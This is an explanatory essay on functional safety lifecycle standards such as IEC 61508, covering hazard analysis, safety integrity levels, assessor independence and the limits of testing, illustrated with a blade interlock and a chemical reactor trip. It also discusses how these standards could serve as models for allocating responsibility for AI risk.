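# Functional safety lifecycle standards as templates for allocating control over AI

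## Functional safety and the idea of allocating control

Functional safety is the part of a system's overall safety that depends on its safety functions working correctly. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical engineering, uses an electric motor as an example in its basic guide to the subject (IEC, 2004). A heat sensor in the windings that cuts the power before the motor overheats is an instance of functional safety. Insulation that withstands high temperatures is not, although it can protect against the same hazard, because it works without having to detect the heat or cut the power in time.

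Engineers build this kind of protection to published standards. IEC 61508, which dates from 1997, covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in every industry and is the basis for more specialised standards. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a vehicle function that works as built but whose specification or performance is inadequate.

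All of these standards divide the work of keeping a machine safe among the people who conceive, build, check, run, change and scrap it. AI regulators have begun to want something similar. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) requires companies to define and allocate four responsibilities for large-scale risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret this requirement and bases part of its advice on best practice in other safety-critical industries.

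### A blade under a cover

Another example from IEC's guide is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When an operator lifts the cover to clean the blade, an interlock switch cuts power to the motor and applies a brake, so the blade stops before a hand can reach it.

In the standard's terms, the machine is the *equipment under control*. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), the part of IEC 61508 that contains the definitions, applies this term to any equipment, machinery, apparatus or plant used for manufacturing, transport, medicine or other activities. A *safety function* brings this equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. For the blade, the hazardous event is a hand touching it while it is moving, and the safe state is the blade at rest.

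Because that definition refers to a specific event, engineers must identify the event before they can define a safety function for it. They do this through a hazard analysis, then specify what the function must do and how dependably it must do it. IEC's guide gives the full specification for the blade. When the cover lifts by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second, at safety integrity level 2 on a scale from 1 to 4. The level depends on how bad the injury could be (an amputation or only a bruise) and how often someone lifts the cover (many times a day or less than once a month).

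The interlock can fail through wear, as when a contact corrodes or a spring snaps. This is a *random hardware failure*, one that happens at an unpredictable moment because a component has physically degraded. Engineers cannot predict when a particular switch will fail, but large numbers of switches fail at a predictable rate, so they can calculate the risk and reduce it with better parts, duplicate parts and regular tests.

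A *systematic failure* comes from a mistake. Suppose the analyst allowed the blade one second to stop, but a quick operator can reach it in half a second. Every machine built to that specification has the same flaw and will fail in the same way whenever the same conditions recur. Replacing the switch or fitting two doesn't help, because the specified stopping time is still too long. Somebody has to change the design, manufacturing process, operating procedure or documentation. According to IEC's definitions, engineers cannot accurately estimate the rate of systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are too hard to predict. The definitions also class every software failure as systematic. Software does not wear out, so when it fails, someone specified it, wrote it or used it wrongly.

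### Why the duties run over a lifecycle

Testing the finished machine is nearly enough to catch mistakes in very simple devices. If a limit switch operates a relay that cuts off a motor, engineers can work out completely what happens under each fault, and the IEC treats such "low complexity" systems more leniently for that reason. Programmable electronics made systems more complex, and the IEC's guide says that in complex systems it is impossible in practice to determine every failure mode or to test all possible behaviour, though testing remains essential.

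The guide also lists causes of dangerous failures, which can arise at any stage of a machine's life. They include incorrect specifications, missing safety functions for some modes of operation, worn hardware, software errors, human error, electromagnetic interference and dips in the power supply. An inspector who checks only the design will miss maintenance errors, while one who checks only the running plant will find specification errors too late, possibly because someone has been injured.

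The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, has published guidance on programmable systems in safety roles since 1987. Its technical guidance for hazardous plants, *Control systems*, recommends reliable hardware, fault-tolerant designs and tests that reveal faults as protection against random failures. For systematic failures, it recommends a properly managed safety lifecycle, together with independence and diversity among the protective systems. A *safety lifecycle* is an ordered series of phases from concept to decommissioning, each with required inputs, activities, outputs and checks. It exists largely because engineers cannot measure the rate of the mistakes that cause systematic failures, so they control the work in which people could make them.

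A fixed lifecycle also helps show that safety work was done. In *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, Ladkin (2008) argues that the lifecycle is meant to give this work a set structure, so that an auditor can confirm that every necessary activity took place. He thinks other models could be sensible too, but that it matters to have exactly one that everybody can follow.

### Thirty-four incidents

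The best-known evidence for spreading duties in this way is a small study of accidents, HSE's *Out of control* (2003; first edition 1995). It examines 34 incidents in which control systems failed and identifies the phase in which the primary cause of each arose. It describes 12 incidents in detail, including a fatal crushing, an amputation, microwave injuries, gas releases and the listing of a drilling rig, and summarises the other 22. A trade report, FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), gives the breakdown by phase. The counts in the last column are calculated from its percentages.

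| Phase of the primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

In 22 of the 34 cases, the problem was present before the system entered service. The largest group began with the specification, when there may have been no machine to inspect. Another seven incidents followed later changes to systems whose original engineers may have done everything right.

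FMLink concluded that about three-fifths of all control system failures are built in before operation begins. The study does not support that conclusion. Even if its 34 incidents had been a random sample, the true share of specification errors could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 60%, and the sample was not random. HSE's stated purpose was to raise awareness through cases in which obvious defects could have been prevented, so accidents that ordinary precautions would not have stopped had little chance of inclusion. The analysts also had to judge which cause of each incident was primary, and they recorded secondary causes as well. They did not count badly specified systems that never hurt anyone.

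The incidents also all date from before 1995, because HSE left the analysis unchanged in the 2003 edition. They therefore predate IEC 61508 and cannot show whether following the standard would have prevented them. HSE maintains that the lessons still apply, which seems right for one modest lesson that does not depend on the exact percentages. Serious accidents have started in every phase, so a scheme that guards only one phase will miss some. The study supports having a lifecycle, but it is much weaker support for any particular way of distributing effort within it.

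### What a standard allocates

A standard never touches the machine, so it may seem odd to speak of it as allocating control. What it allocates is authority and duty among people. For each phase of the lifecycle, it settles the answers to five questions:

1. Who decides?
2. What must they know?
3. What do they hand on?
4. Who checks them?
5. Who can stop or reopen the work?

These questions are a way of reading the standards, which do not list them. In the blade example, the specifier or developer decides that cleaning the blade is dangerous enough to need a safety function. To decide well, they must know how, and how often, operators really clean the machine. They then pass on a written requirement (5 mm, one second, level 2). Under IEC's guide, such requirements must be complete before anyone designs the safety system. A verifier then checks each phase's output against what that phase had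 to deliver.

Suppose that some years later the plant's manager wants a heavier blade, which takes two seconds to stop. IEC's definitions include an *impact analysis*, which works out how a change to one part will affect the others. The person doing it should notice that the new blade would exceed the one-second limit and send the work back to the people who can revise the requirement or the brake. If no one is responsible for checking, or if the person who notices the problem can't halt the change, the factory has created the conditions for an accident much like the seven in HSE's table.

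IEC is now revising parts of the standard. Among other changes, a third edition of the general requirements would make the requirements on competence more detailed and add new ones on how independent the people who assure safety must be (IEC, 2026). Voting on that text closed on November 13, 2026, and the 2010 edition is still the published one. The draft definitions in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) add terms for levels of independence and for artificial intelligence as a class of software technology.

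The allocation can have legal force. Ladkin notes that HSE uses IEC 61508 to measure whether a company has reduced risk as low as reasonably practicable, which English law requires. A company that follows the standard must have documents showing that it divided the work as the lifecycle prescribes. Without them, an assessor may find that the company did not follow the standard, and failing to follow it can be a criminal offence in some countries.

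Operators also receive a share of control, though a smaller one than an outsider might expect. Under IEC's definitions, a person can be part of a safety-related system, for example by reading a warning and shutting a valve. HSE treats that person as a component that may fail. In its guidance, HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action once in every ten demands. It allows a figure of one in a hundred only where designers have taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. At those failure rates, it would be unwise to leave safety to the operator, and most of the decisions that protect the operator are made by people who may never meet them.

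IEC defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and tolerable risk as risk that is accepted in a given context based on the current values of society. Ladkin points out that the definition leaves open who does the accepting, whether lawmakers, the people exposed to the harm or somebody else. When he wrote, more than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads and people kept driving, so read literally, the definition makes those roads safe. The standard can therefore make an engineer responsible for meeting a risk target, while the authority to set that target lies outside the lifecycle.

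### Meaningful human control

Philosophers came to the problem of control through the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but there was no detailed account of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) supplied one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and they intended it to cover self-driving cars and other civilian systems too. They start by observing that having a human present is not enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process without having much control over it. They then set out two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

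The condition called *tracking* requires the system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A classifier of animal photographs shows how a system can fail this condition. It told wolves from huskies with great success, but it did so by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The relevant reasons can be the operator's or those of designers, lawmakers or others along the chain.

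*Tracing* requires at least one person, somewhere in the design or use of the system, who can understand what it is capable of and what effects it may have, and who can also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the same person to have both kinds of understanding. In their example, programmers know a weapon's limits well but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. No one in this example satisfies the condition, although everyone means well.

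### The specification that everything rests on

Each hand-over in the life of the blade depends on a one-sentence requirement that someone wrote before design began. The designer builds to it, the verifier checks against it, and the person who reviews a later change goes back to it. The developers of a system that learns its behaviour from data cannot write such a requirement for much of what the system will do, and with a general-purpose model they may not know what product it will end up in. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, told a workshop on AI standards that there was only limited guidance on how to specify, design and verify functionally safe AI systems. Engineers have written a good deal of guidance since, but the harder question is whether this division of duties can still work when nobody can specify the behaviour in advance.

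## Duties in IEC 61508 from concept to decommissioning

IEC 61508 divides the life of a safety system into sixteen phases. One phase's output is usually the next one's input, so later teams build on any mistake that nobody catches.

The first edition (1998, from a final draft of December 1997) and the current one (2010) both have sixteen phases, but the middle phases differ. In the 2010 edition, IEC added a separate specification for the electronic safety system and grouped all other kinds of protection as "other risk reduction measures". The table follows the 2010 order.

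| Phases | Input | Output | Usual holder of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2. Concept; overall scope | Facts about the equipment, its surroundings and the law | A documented boundary for the analysis | Plant owner, with consultants |
| 3. Hazard and risk analysis | That boundary | Hazards, the events leading to them, and their risks | Plant owner, with consultants |
| 4–5. Overall safety requirements; allocation | The hazard and risk analysis | Safety functions, each assigned to a protective system | Plant owner, with consultants |
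| 6–8. Planning of operation and maintenance, validation, and installation | The overall safety requirements | A plan for each | Plant owner and contractors |
| 9–10. System requirements; realisation | The functions assigned to the electronic system | A detailed specification and a system that meets it | System supplier |
| 11. Other risk reduction measures | The functions assigned to them | Confirmation that each measure meets its requirements | Specialist suppliers |
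| 12–13. Installation and commissioning; validation | The plans and the overall safety requirements | An installed system that meets the overall requirements | Contractor, then plant owner |
| 14. Operation, maintenance and repair | The operation and maintenance plan | Continued safety and a dated log | Plant operator |
| 15. Modification and retrofit | An authorised request | A changed system that is still safe, and a log | Plant operator, with whoever redoes earlier phases |
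| 16. Decommissioning or disposal | An authorised request | A safe shutdown and a log | Plant operator |

IEC 61508 does not say which company does what, so the last column shows a common division on process plants such as refineries. *Understanding safety life cycles*, an article on the trade site Automation.com, assigns the first five phases to the plant's owner, probably working with expert consultants. The other entries describe typical practice.

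The sequence is flexible. IEC describes its diagram as a simplified view and treats returning to earlier phases as essential to development. A company may even use a different lifecycle if it specifies the alternative during planning and still meets every objective and requirement. The standard is therefore looser than Ladkin's picture of a single lifecycle that everybody follows.

### A reactor with a pressure trip

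Suppose a chemical company plans a reactor in which liquid A flows slowly into a tank of liquid B. A stirrer mixes the two, they react and give off heat, and cooling water carries the heat away. If the cooling fails, the pressure rises and the tank could burst. The company therefore wants a pressure trip, in which a sensor, a small computer and a valve cut off the flow of A when the pressure reaches 8 bar.

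The trip closes a valve to cut off A, which stops the reaction only if A has been reacting about as fast as it arrives. If the stirrer stops for a while, unreacted A collects in the vessel, and when an operator restarts the stirrer, the accumulated A reacts all at once. The vessel then bursts even though the valve closes on time. This is a systematic failure, so better parts won't fix it, but people in most of the sixteen lifecycle phases have some chance to catch it.

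### Phases 1 to 5: working out what the protection must do

In the *concept* phase, someone has to get to know the equipment thoroughly, including what it must do and where it will stand. They find out whether the substances are toxic, corrosive, explosive or reactive, look up the safety regulations and consider hazards from neighbouring equipment. A process chemist could stop the error at this point by reporting that A builds up whenever mixing stops.

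In the *scope* phase, the engineers set the boundary of the hazard analysis. They specify which equipment and outside events it must cover, and which kinds of initiating event, such as component failures, faulty procedures and human error. If they leave out the stirrer motor, the analysts in the next phase have no instruction to examine it.

Analysts should find the problem during the *hazard and risk analysis*. They must consider all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults and misuse, and pay particular attention to abnormal or infrequent modes of operation, such as a restart after a stirrer failure. For each hazardous event, they work out the sequences that lead to it, its likelihood and the harm it would do. They must also consider whether the company can remove the hazard altogether. Since the second edition (IEC, 2010), they have also had to consider malicious and unauthorised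 actions.

The analysts write down their assumptions, including how often they expect the protection to be needed and how much they rely on an operator stepping in. Somebody must then keep the analysis up to date until the plant closes. If a later decision changes the basis of an earlier one, the analysts must do further analysis. IEC gives the example of a safety-related valve. The analysts first find that it could fail open or closed, but the detailed design of the control system shows that it could also oscillate, which creates a new route to an accident.

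Next, the specifier turns each hazard into *overall safety requirements*, which state what must happen and how much risk it must remove. IEC does not expect these requirements to name a technology yet. For the reactor, one might be "Keep the pressure below the vessel's limit after any loss of cooling or stirring." A specifier who starts instead with a mechanism, such as "Close the feed valve at 8 bar," may never ask whether it produces that result.

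The specifier must also decide how far to trust the reactor's ordinary control system, which regulates temperature and flow. If the company does not want to treat the control system as safety-related, it must keep that system separate from the protection systems and support the claimed failure rate with data. The claimed rate can't be lower than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours.

*Allocation* assigns each safety function to an electronic system, to another measure such as a relief valve, or to both. The engineers must consider what skills will be available throughout the plant's life. IEC warns that companies often underestimate what complex technology requires of their staff, and that something simpler may work just as well. For instance, the reactor's designers could wire the stirrer so that the flow of A stops whenever the stirrer does.

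To count as independent protections, a trip and a relief valve must work in different ways, use different types of equipment and have enough physical separation. They may not share operating, maintenance or test procedures, or any parts or services whose failure would disable both. If they don't meet all these criteria, an analysis has to show that they are still independent enough. The criteria do not mention shared assumptions. A relief valve sized for the slow pressure rise that follows a cooling failure could meet every criterion and still be too small for the sudden reaction that defeats the trip.

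### Phases 6 to 8: planning before the system exists

The three planning phases all start from the overall safety requirements, and they bring in people who have had no formal say so far. The *operation and maintenance plan* covers routine tests, limits on running the plant while the protection is faulty, and when staff may bypass it. IEC 61508 requires the planners to agree this plan with the people who will be responsible for operating and maintaining the plant. Someone who has run a similar reactor probably knows that stirrers stop and how operators respond.

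The *validation plan* specifies who will test the finished protection, how they will test it and what counts as a pass. It also lists the relevant modes of operation, from start-up to shutdown, including foreseeable abnormal conditions. If the planner adds a restart with unreacted A in the vessel, the later tests may expose the flaw. The *installation and commissioning plan* assigns responsibility for each part of that work and defines when the equipment is ready.

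### Phases 9 to 13: building and testing

The *system requirements* set out the details of the allocated functions, such as the pressure threshold and the response time. In *realisation*, the supplier designs and builds a system to meet them. The management rules require suppliers to deliver what the organisation responsible for the phase has specified and to have a suitable quality management system. A supplier whose trip reliably closes the feed valve at 8 bar has therefore done its job. Its engineers may well ask what happens if the stirrer stops, but a narrow contract gives them little reason to.

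IEC 61508 covers *other risk reduction measures* only in outline. The relief valve needs a specification, and someone must confirm that the valve meets it, but its detailed design falls under other standards. During *installation and commissioning*, the contractor records what was done and how the team resolved failures and incompatibilities. Checks at this stage can catch errors such as a sensor on the wrong pipe, but a mistake about the chemistry should be found earlier.

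*Validation* compares the installed protection with the overall safety requirements from phase 4. If a result differs from what the testers expected, they must document their analysis and their decision to continue or return to an earlier stage. Their ability to catch the reactor's flaw depends on the wording of a requirement written much earlier. The trip passes if the requirement is just a closed valve, but fails if the requirement is a safe pressure after any loss of stirring and the plan includes a restart.

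### Phase 14: operation

Operators and maintenance staff follow the plan and keep a dated log of when and why the protection had to act, how it performed, what faults routine tests revealed and any changes to the plant.

The log lets the company check the analysts' assumptions against experience. Suppose they expected the trip to act once in ten years and it has acted three times in one year. Even if it worked every time, the plant is riskier than the analysis allowed, because each extra demand is another chance for the trip to fail. In IEC's example of how to manage this, a demand rate above the prediction leads to a revised risk analysis and, if the protection no longer reduces the risk enough, a request for modification. On the reactor, a log entry showing that the pressure kept rising after the valve had closed could be the last warning before an accident.

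### The rules that run through every phase

Management duties run in parallel with the phases. Each organisation with overall responsibility for one or more phases must identify the people, departments and organisations that will carry out and review the work, including regulators where relevant. It must tell the people responsible for managing functional safety what their duties are. The organisations involved must formally review and agree on these arrangements. They also need procedures for investigating dangerous incidents and following up recommendations promptly.

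**Competence.** In the first edition, IEC advises companies to assess everyone's training, experience and qualifications against the particular application. The assessment should be stricter when a failure would do more harm or when the design is newer. An engineer with ten years' experience programming boiler trips may still know too little about reactive chemicals. The 61508 Association, an industry group, stresses in its *Competence Guidelines* that competence must match a person's specific duties, and that companies must keep refreshing and reassessing it.

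**Documentation.** Each phase must produce enough information for people to carry out the next phase and check the work. The documents must be accurate, searchable, version-controlled and easy for their users to understand. Each party needs to hold only the information required for its own activity, which keeps the paperwork manageable. The engineer who programs a safety trip may therefore never read the hazard analysis that explains why it exists.

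**Verification.** Verifiers check each phase's output by review, analysis or testing, and they plan the check during that phase. Verification is good at finding requirements that a designer has missed. But a verifier who compares the trip with its specification will find nothing wrong, because the error is in the specification. Whoever verifies the hazard analysis is much more likely to find it.

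A functional safety assessment judges more broadly whether the protection has achieved functional safety. The assessors must have access to everyone involved in the lifecycle and to all relevant information and equipment. They may assess each phase separately or several together, but they must do an assessment before the hazards are present. For the reactor, that means before the first chemicals go in. They should also assess the design tools, such as compilers.

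At the end of the assessment, the assessors recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. The company must have a procedure for resolving their recommendations, but the first edition's clauses on assessment do not give the assessors the power to keep a plant shut. A company that wants them to have this power must grant it in its own rules or in a contract. Otherwise, only a manager or a regulator could stop the reactor from starting.

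Auditors periodically check whether people are following the safety procedures and whether those procedures are suitable. The company has to decide how often to hold audits and how independent the auditors should be.

### Independence that rises with the stakes

Under IEC 61508, the worse the possible accident, the more independent assessors must be of the people whose work they judge. During realisation, the required independence depends on the highest safety integrity level (SIL) of any function the system performs. In the other phases, it depends on what would happen if the protection failed when needed.

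| Typical consequence of failure | SIL during realisation | Minimum independence of the assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 1 | Independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | 2 | Independent person or department |
| Several deaths | 3 | Independent department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | 4 | Independent organisation |

Where the table gives two options, the more independent one is more appropriate if the design is new, complex or not standardised, or if the company has little experience with similar designs. A burst reactor could kill several people, so an independent department might be enough for a plant's tenth reactor of the same type, but the first would probably need an independent organisation. The first edition "highly recommended" these levels, and companies that chose a lower one were expected to explain why. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*,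 a guide by a maker of industrial control systems, reproduces the corresponding table from 2010, in which these levels are the minimum required.

A large firm may use its own risk assessment unit as the independent organisation if the unit's management and resources are separate from those of the development team, but a small firm may have to hire outsiders even when only an independent person is required.

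Assessors are better placed than most to catch the reactor's flaw because they can speak to both the chemist and the trip's designer. But an independent assessor may not know what to ask, so IEC 61508 also requires assessors to be competent.

### Changing the reactor, step by step

Suppose the company corrected the trip before start-up, and three years later it wants to raise output by using a more concentrated form of A. It doesn't plan to change the trip, but IEC 61508 lists changes to the equipment or its use among the reasons for a modification request, along with new laws, repeated systematic faults, poor performance and audit findings. The standard's first edition sets out the following procedure.

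1. **Request.** Someone with the authority to do so issues a request that states the proposed change, the reasons for it and the hazards that it may affect.
2. **Impact analysis.** An analyst works out what the change would do to every safety system. This includes enough hazard and risk analysis to determine which earlier phases the company must repeat, and how thoroughly. The analyst must consider other changes under way at the same time, and safety both during the work and afterwards. In this case, they should find that the stronger liquid releases more heat per litre.
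3. **Authorisation.** The decision to go ahead must depend on the results of the impact analysis. A manager who has already ordered the new chemical is not in a good position to make it.
4. **Return to an earlier phase.** If the change affects functional safety, the company must go back to an "appropriate" phase and carry out every later phase again. In practice, that should be the earliest one whose output no longer holds. For the stronger liquid, it is the hazard analysis or even the concept phase, where the chemist described the reaction.
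5. **Reverification and revalidation.** The team checks the affected data and results again and updates the documents. It can't assume that the tests used before the reactor first started are still valid, or that they are practical on a running plant. A dated log records the request, the analysis and the new results.

The procedure is weakest before its first step, because someone has to recognise a change before they can request it. If the purchasing department treats the stronger liquid as a cheaper way to buy the same product, nobody writes a request and none of these checks takes place. The operation and maintenance plan gives some protection because it must define the scope of maintenance as distinct from modification, but people still have to notice that a change is being made.

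### Taking the reactor out of service

Decommissioning follows much the same procedure and also starts with an authorised request. An analyst assesses how closing and dismantling the plant would affect functional safety, and permission to proceed depends on the result. IEC 61508 requires this analysis to cover adjacent equipment and the safety systems that protect it.

Suppose a second reactor next door draws its emergency cooling water from pumps that belong to the first. An analyst who looked only at the first reactor's drawings would conclude that the pumps could be scrapped when production ends. The second reactor's operators know the pumps are still needed, and they can prevent the mistake if the analyst asks them or if their reactor's documents record where the water comes from.

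The company then writes a plan for shutting down and dismantling the safety systems. The order of these steps matters because residues can still react while workers drain and clean the vessel. Automation World's *Safety*, a trade article on the lifecycle, advises companies to keep the required safety functions working during decommissioning. The reactor may also need different protection during cleaning, which can involve substances it never held in normal use. If any of the work affects a safety system, including the neighbour's, the company must return to an appropriate earlier phase, as it would for a modification. It keeps a dated log of the work, the plan and the impact analysis.

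### Which company holds each duty

One company might own a modern plant, another design it, a third supply the trip and a fourth maintain the trip. IEC 61508 gives duties to whoever has "overall responsibility" for a phase but leaves others to decide who that is, which they do largely through contracts. If a supplier agrees to provide a trip to the owner's drawing, the question of the stirrer stays with the owner. If the supplier instead agrees to protect the reactor against overpressure, it takes on at least part of that question. A contract is dangerous when it lets each side believe that the other has done the analysis, and the formal review by all the organisations involved is a chance to discover the misunderstanding.

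Standards for particular industries narrow the gap. One of IEC's main aims for IEC 61508 is to help sector committees write such standards, because these committees know their own sector's risks and working arrangements. IEC 61511 is the standard for the process industries. According to *Understanding safety life cycles*, plant operators and safety system designers follow IEC 61511 and use equipment that manufacturers developed under IEC 61508. Even so, IEC 61511 doesn't name the responsible company in every clause. The engineering company ABB quotes one such clause in a paper on functional safety management. It requires people, departments and organisations to be competent in the activities "for which they are accountable", so somebody still has to decide who is accountable for each activity.

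The 61508 Association, an industry group, takes a firmer line in *The 61508 Directors Hymn sheet* (2023), a short list of advice for company directors. It says that they cannot subcontract or delegate responsibility for functional safety management. It also advises them to insist that the companies they work with have their own management system, and not to accept a supplier's resident "expert" as proof of one. This advice is not a clause of the standard, but it is a sensible reading of it. The reactor's owner can pay a consultant to carry out the hazard analysis, but must still make sure that the consultant is competent and that somebody acts on the findings.

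### The third edition

The third edition had not been published by the beginning of December 2026. After the November vote, IEC's general requirements and Part 7, which describes techniques and measures, were still officially in development. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

The biggest change to the division of duties concerns independence. In the first edition, the tables of minimum independence apply only to assessment, and IEC leaves the independence of verifiers largely to sector standards. In the draft that IEC put to a vote in 2025, a mandatory annex sets minimum levels for verification, for validation, and for audit together with assessment. Audit also gets its own clause. This should help with errors like the one in the reactor, because an independent verifier could question the hazard analysis long before an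 assessor arrives. It will also cost more, especially for small firms with few people to spare.

The final list of changes includes the more detailed requirements on competence, but the 2025 draft's list does not. This suggests that the committee added them late in the process, or at least did not consider them significant until then.

The changes on human factors are smaller. Like the 2010 edition, the 2025 draft does not consider in detail how to design safety systems around the people who form part of them. It adds that a safety strategy must consider how people influence functional safety, but IEC limits the new requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers readers to outside guidance. The reactor's analysts would have to consider an operator who restarts the stirrer, but the people who design the operator's screen would find much less help in the standard.

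Other revisions are more technical. The consultancy Gofore (2025) reports clearer rules for qualifying development tools, requirements for data communication that were previously in separate standards, and new guidance on programmable chips. IEC has also rewritten the Part 7 annex on "proven in use" components, whose service record a company uses as evidence of dependability. The new edition also clarifies how the standard applies to AI software.

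The 2010 edition describes the lifecycle as a "technical framework" for dealing with safety activities. The 2025 draft changes this to "organisational framework", which fits the way companies already use the standard.

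## Safety integrity levels and the limits of testing

IEC 61508 gives each of its four safety integrity levels (SILs) a range of failure probabilities on each of two scales. *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) shows the two scales side by side.

| SIL | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure on each demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
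|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The low-demand scale is for standby functions, such as the reactor's pressure trip, that the plant needs no more than once a year. The hourly scale is for functions that operate more often or continuously. On the Copenhagen Metro, for example, speed control is SIL 4 and door control is SIL 3, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways. Each hourly figure is the on-demand figure divided by 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year.

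Nobody may claim a lower failure figure for a single system than the bottom of the SIL 4 range. The IEC considers this the limit of what relatively complex electronics can currently achieve.

### Choosing a level for the reactor

Suppose the reactor's pressure rises dangerously once in ten years, and the vessel would burst each time if nothing intervened. The company can tolerate 0.0002 bursts per year, or one burst in 5,000 years.

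1. Without the trip, the vessel would burst 0.1 times a year.
2. The tolerable frequency is 0.0002 a year, so the trip must reduce the risk by a factor of 0.1 / 0.0002 = 500.
3. The trip may therefore fail on at most 1 / 500 = 0.002 of demands, which is in the SIL 2 range.

The level is less precise than the target. A trip that fails once in a hundred demands is at the edge of SIL 2, but it would let the vessel burst about once in 1,000 years, five times as often as the company can tolerate. The specification should therefore state the target of 0.002 as well as the level.

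The answer also depends on the demand rate. At three demands a year, the rate in the earlier plant log example, the same trip would let the vessel burst about once in 170 years. The calculation assumes that whatever raises the pressure does not also disable the trip.

### From good practice to a probability

Engineers can check the 0.002 against known failure rates for worn parts, but they have no such rates for mistakes like the stirrer flaw.

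In its 2025 draft, IEC accepts that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The whole scheme depends on a rule that a company may still treat the target as achieved if it has met all of the standard's requirements, which IEC bases on industrial experience and judgement.

Specialists disagree about what the numerical targets imply for software. In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) reads them as applying to random failures of whole safety functions, with no explicit figure for software. In *SILs and Software*, Bishop (2005) thinks they imply that the software should also not fail more often than the target. The draft's wording is closer to Bishop's reading because it lets a company claim the target despite the systematic failures that nobody can quantify.

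The case for the step is mainly practical. Somebody has to decide how much checking is enough, and a SIL sets the amount of work according to the size of the risk. As Redmill describes it, SIL 1 requires sound basic practice, including documented decisions, thorough verification and independent assessment, and each higher level adds rigour. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) criticise the numerical claims but accept that matching practices to the stakes is reasonable in principle.

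A standard can also be useful without justifying a number. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA paper by Graydon and Holloway based on a 2014 workshop, lists ways it might help, such as teaching developers good habits, keeping incompetent firms out of the market, and giving certifiers the leverage to demand a safer design.

Redmill argues that following the process for a safety integrity level (SIL) produces some evidence, but usually not enough to show that the system meets its target. He takes an example of the mistake from two other engineers, Hamilton and Rees, in which a developer who was asked for a SIL 2 system follows the SIL 2 process and concludes that the result is a SIL 2 system. Redmill also objects to suppliers who advertise a "SIL 3 pump", because whether a pump's failure is dangerous depends on what the pump is used for.

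Bishop tested the link between process and failure rate on a real project that followed a SIL 1 process. Its developers found 800 faults in 200,000 lines of code, 25 of them dangerous. Bishop estimated from the rate of fault discovery that one or two dangerous faults remained. Using a worst-case formula, he predicted a dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours, whereas SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between failures. The system then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the prediction was probably pessimistic, but even Bishop's most generous estimate was only 14,000 hours. The system was still acceptable because other safeguards limited the consequences of a failure.

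One project is not enough to establish how often this happens, though Bishop says its data are fairly typical of SIL 1 developments. He also points out that the same methods leave more faults in a bigger program. At three faults per thousand lines, a thousand-line program has three faults and a million-line program has 3,000, so it is hard to see how one set of techniques could deliver the same failure rate for both.

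A developer's past successes add only limited confidence that its next product will meet its target. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider a process that has met its target in all *n* previous uses. Someone with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. Even this estimate is optimistic, because developers rarely know whether their earlier products met ultra-high dependability targets.

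Graydon and Holloway conclude that little is known about whether such standards work, which is a weaker claim than saying that they don't. They are not convinced by the argument that industries using these standards have good safety records. The same careful developers might have built safe systems without a standard, and nobody has properly measured the correlation between following a standard and operating safely. A standard that worked for older systems may also work less well for more complex or autonomous ones.

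It seems best to treat the step as a rule for when a company has done enough work, not as a measurement. Under that reading, a SIL 2 certificate means that people did the work a committee considered appropriate for a failure probability in the SIL 2 range. This also moves some control from the project's engineers to the committee, whose judgement replaces a measurement that nobody on the project can make.

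### How much testing would be enough

Testing seems to avoid the problem, since a tester can count failures without knowing what caused them. If a system fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for *t* hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−λ*t*).

Now suppose the tester sees no failures and wants confidence *C* that the true rate is below a target λ₀. The run must be long enough that a system failing at exactly the target rate would have had only a 1 − *C* chance of surviving it:

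e^(−λ₀*t*) = 1 − *C*, so *t* = −ln(1 − *C*) / λ₀

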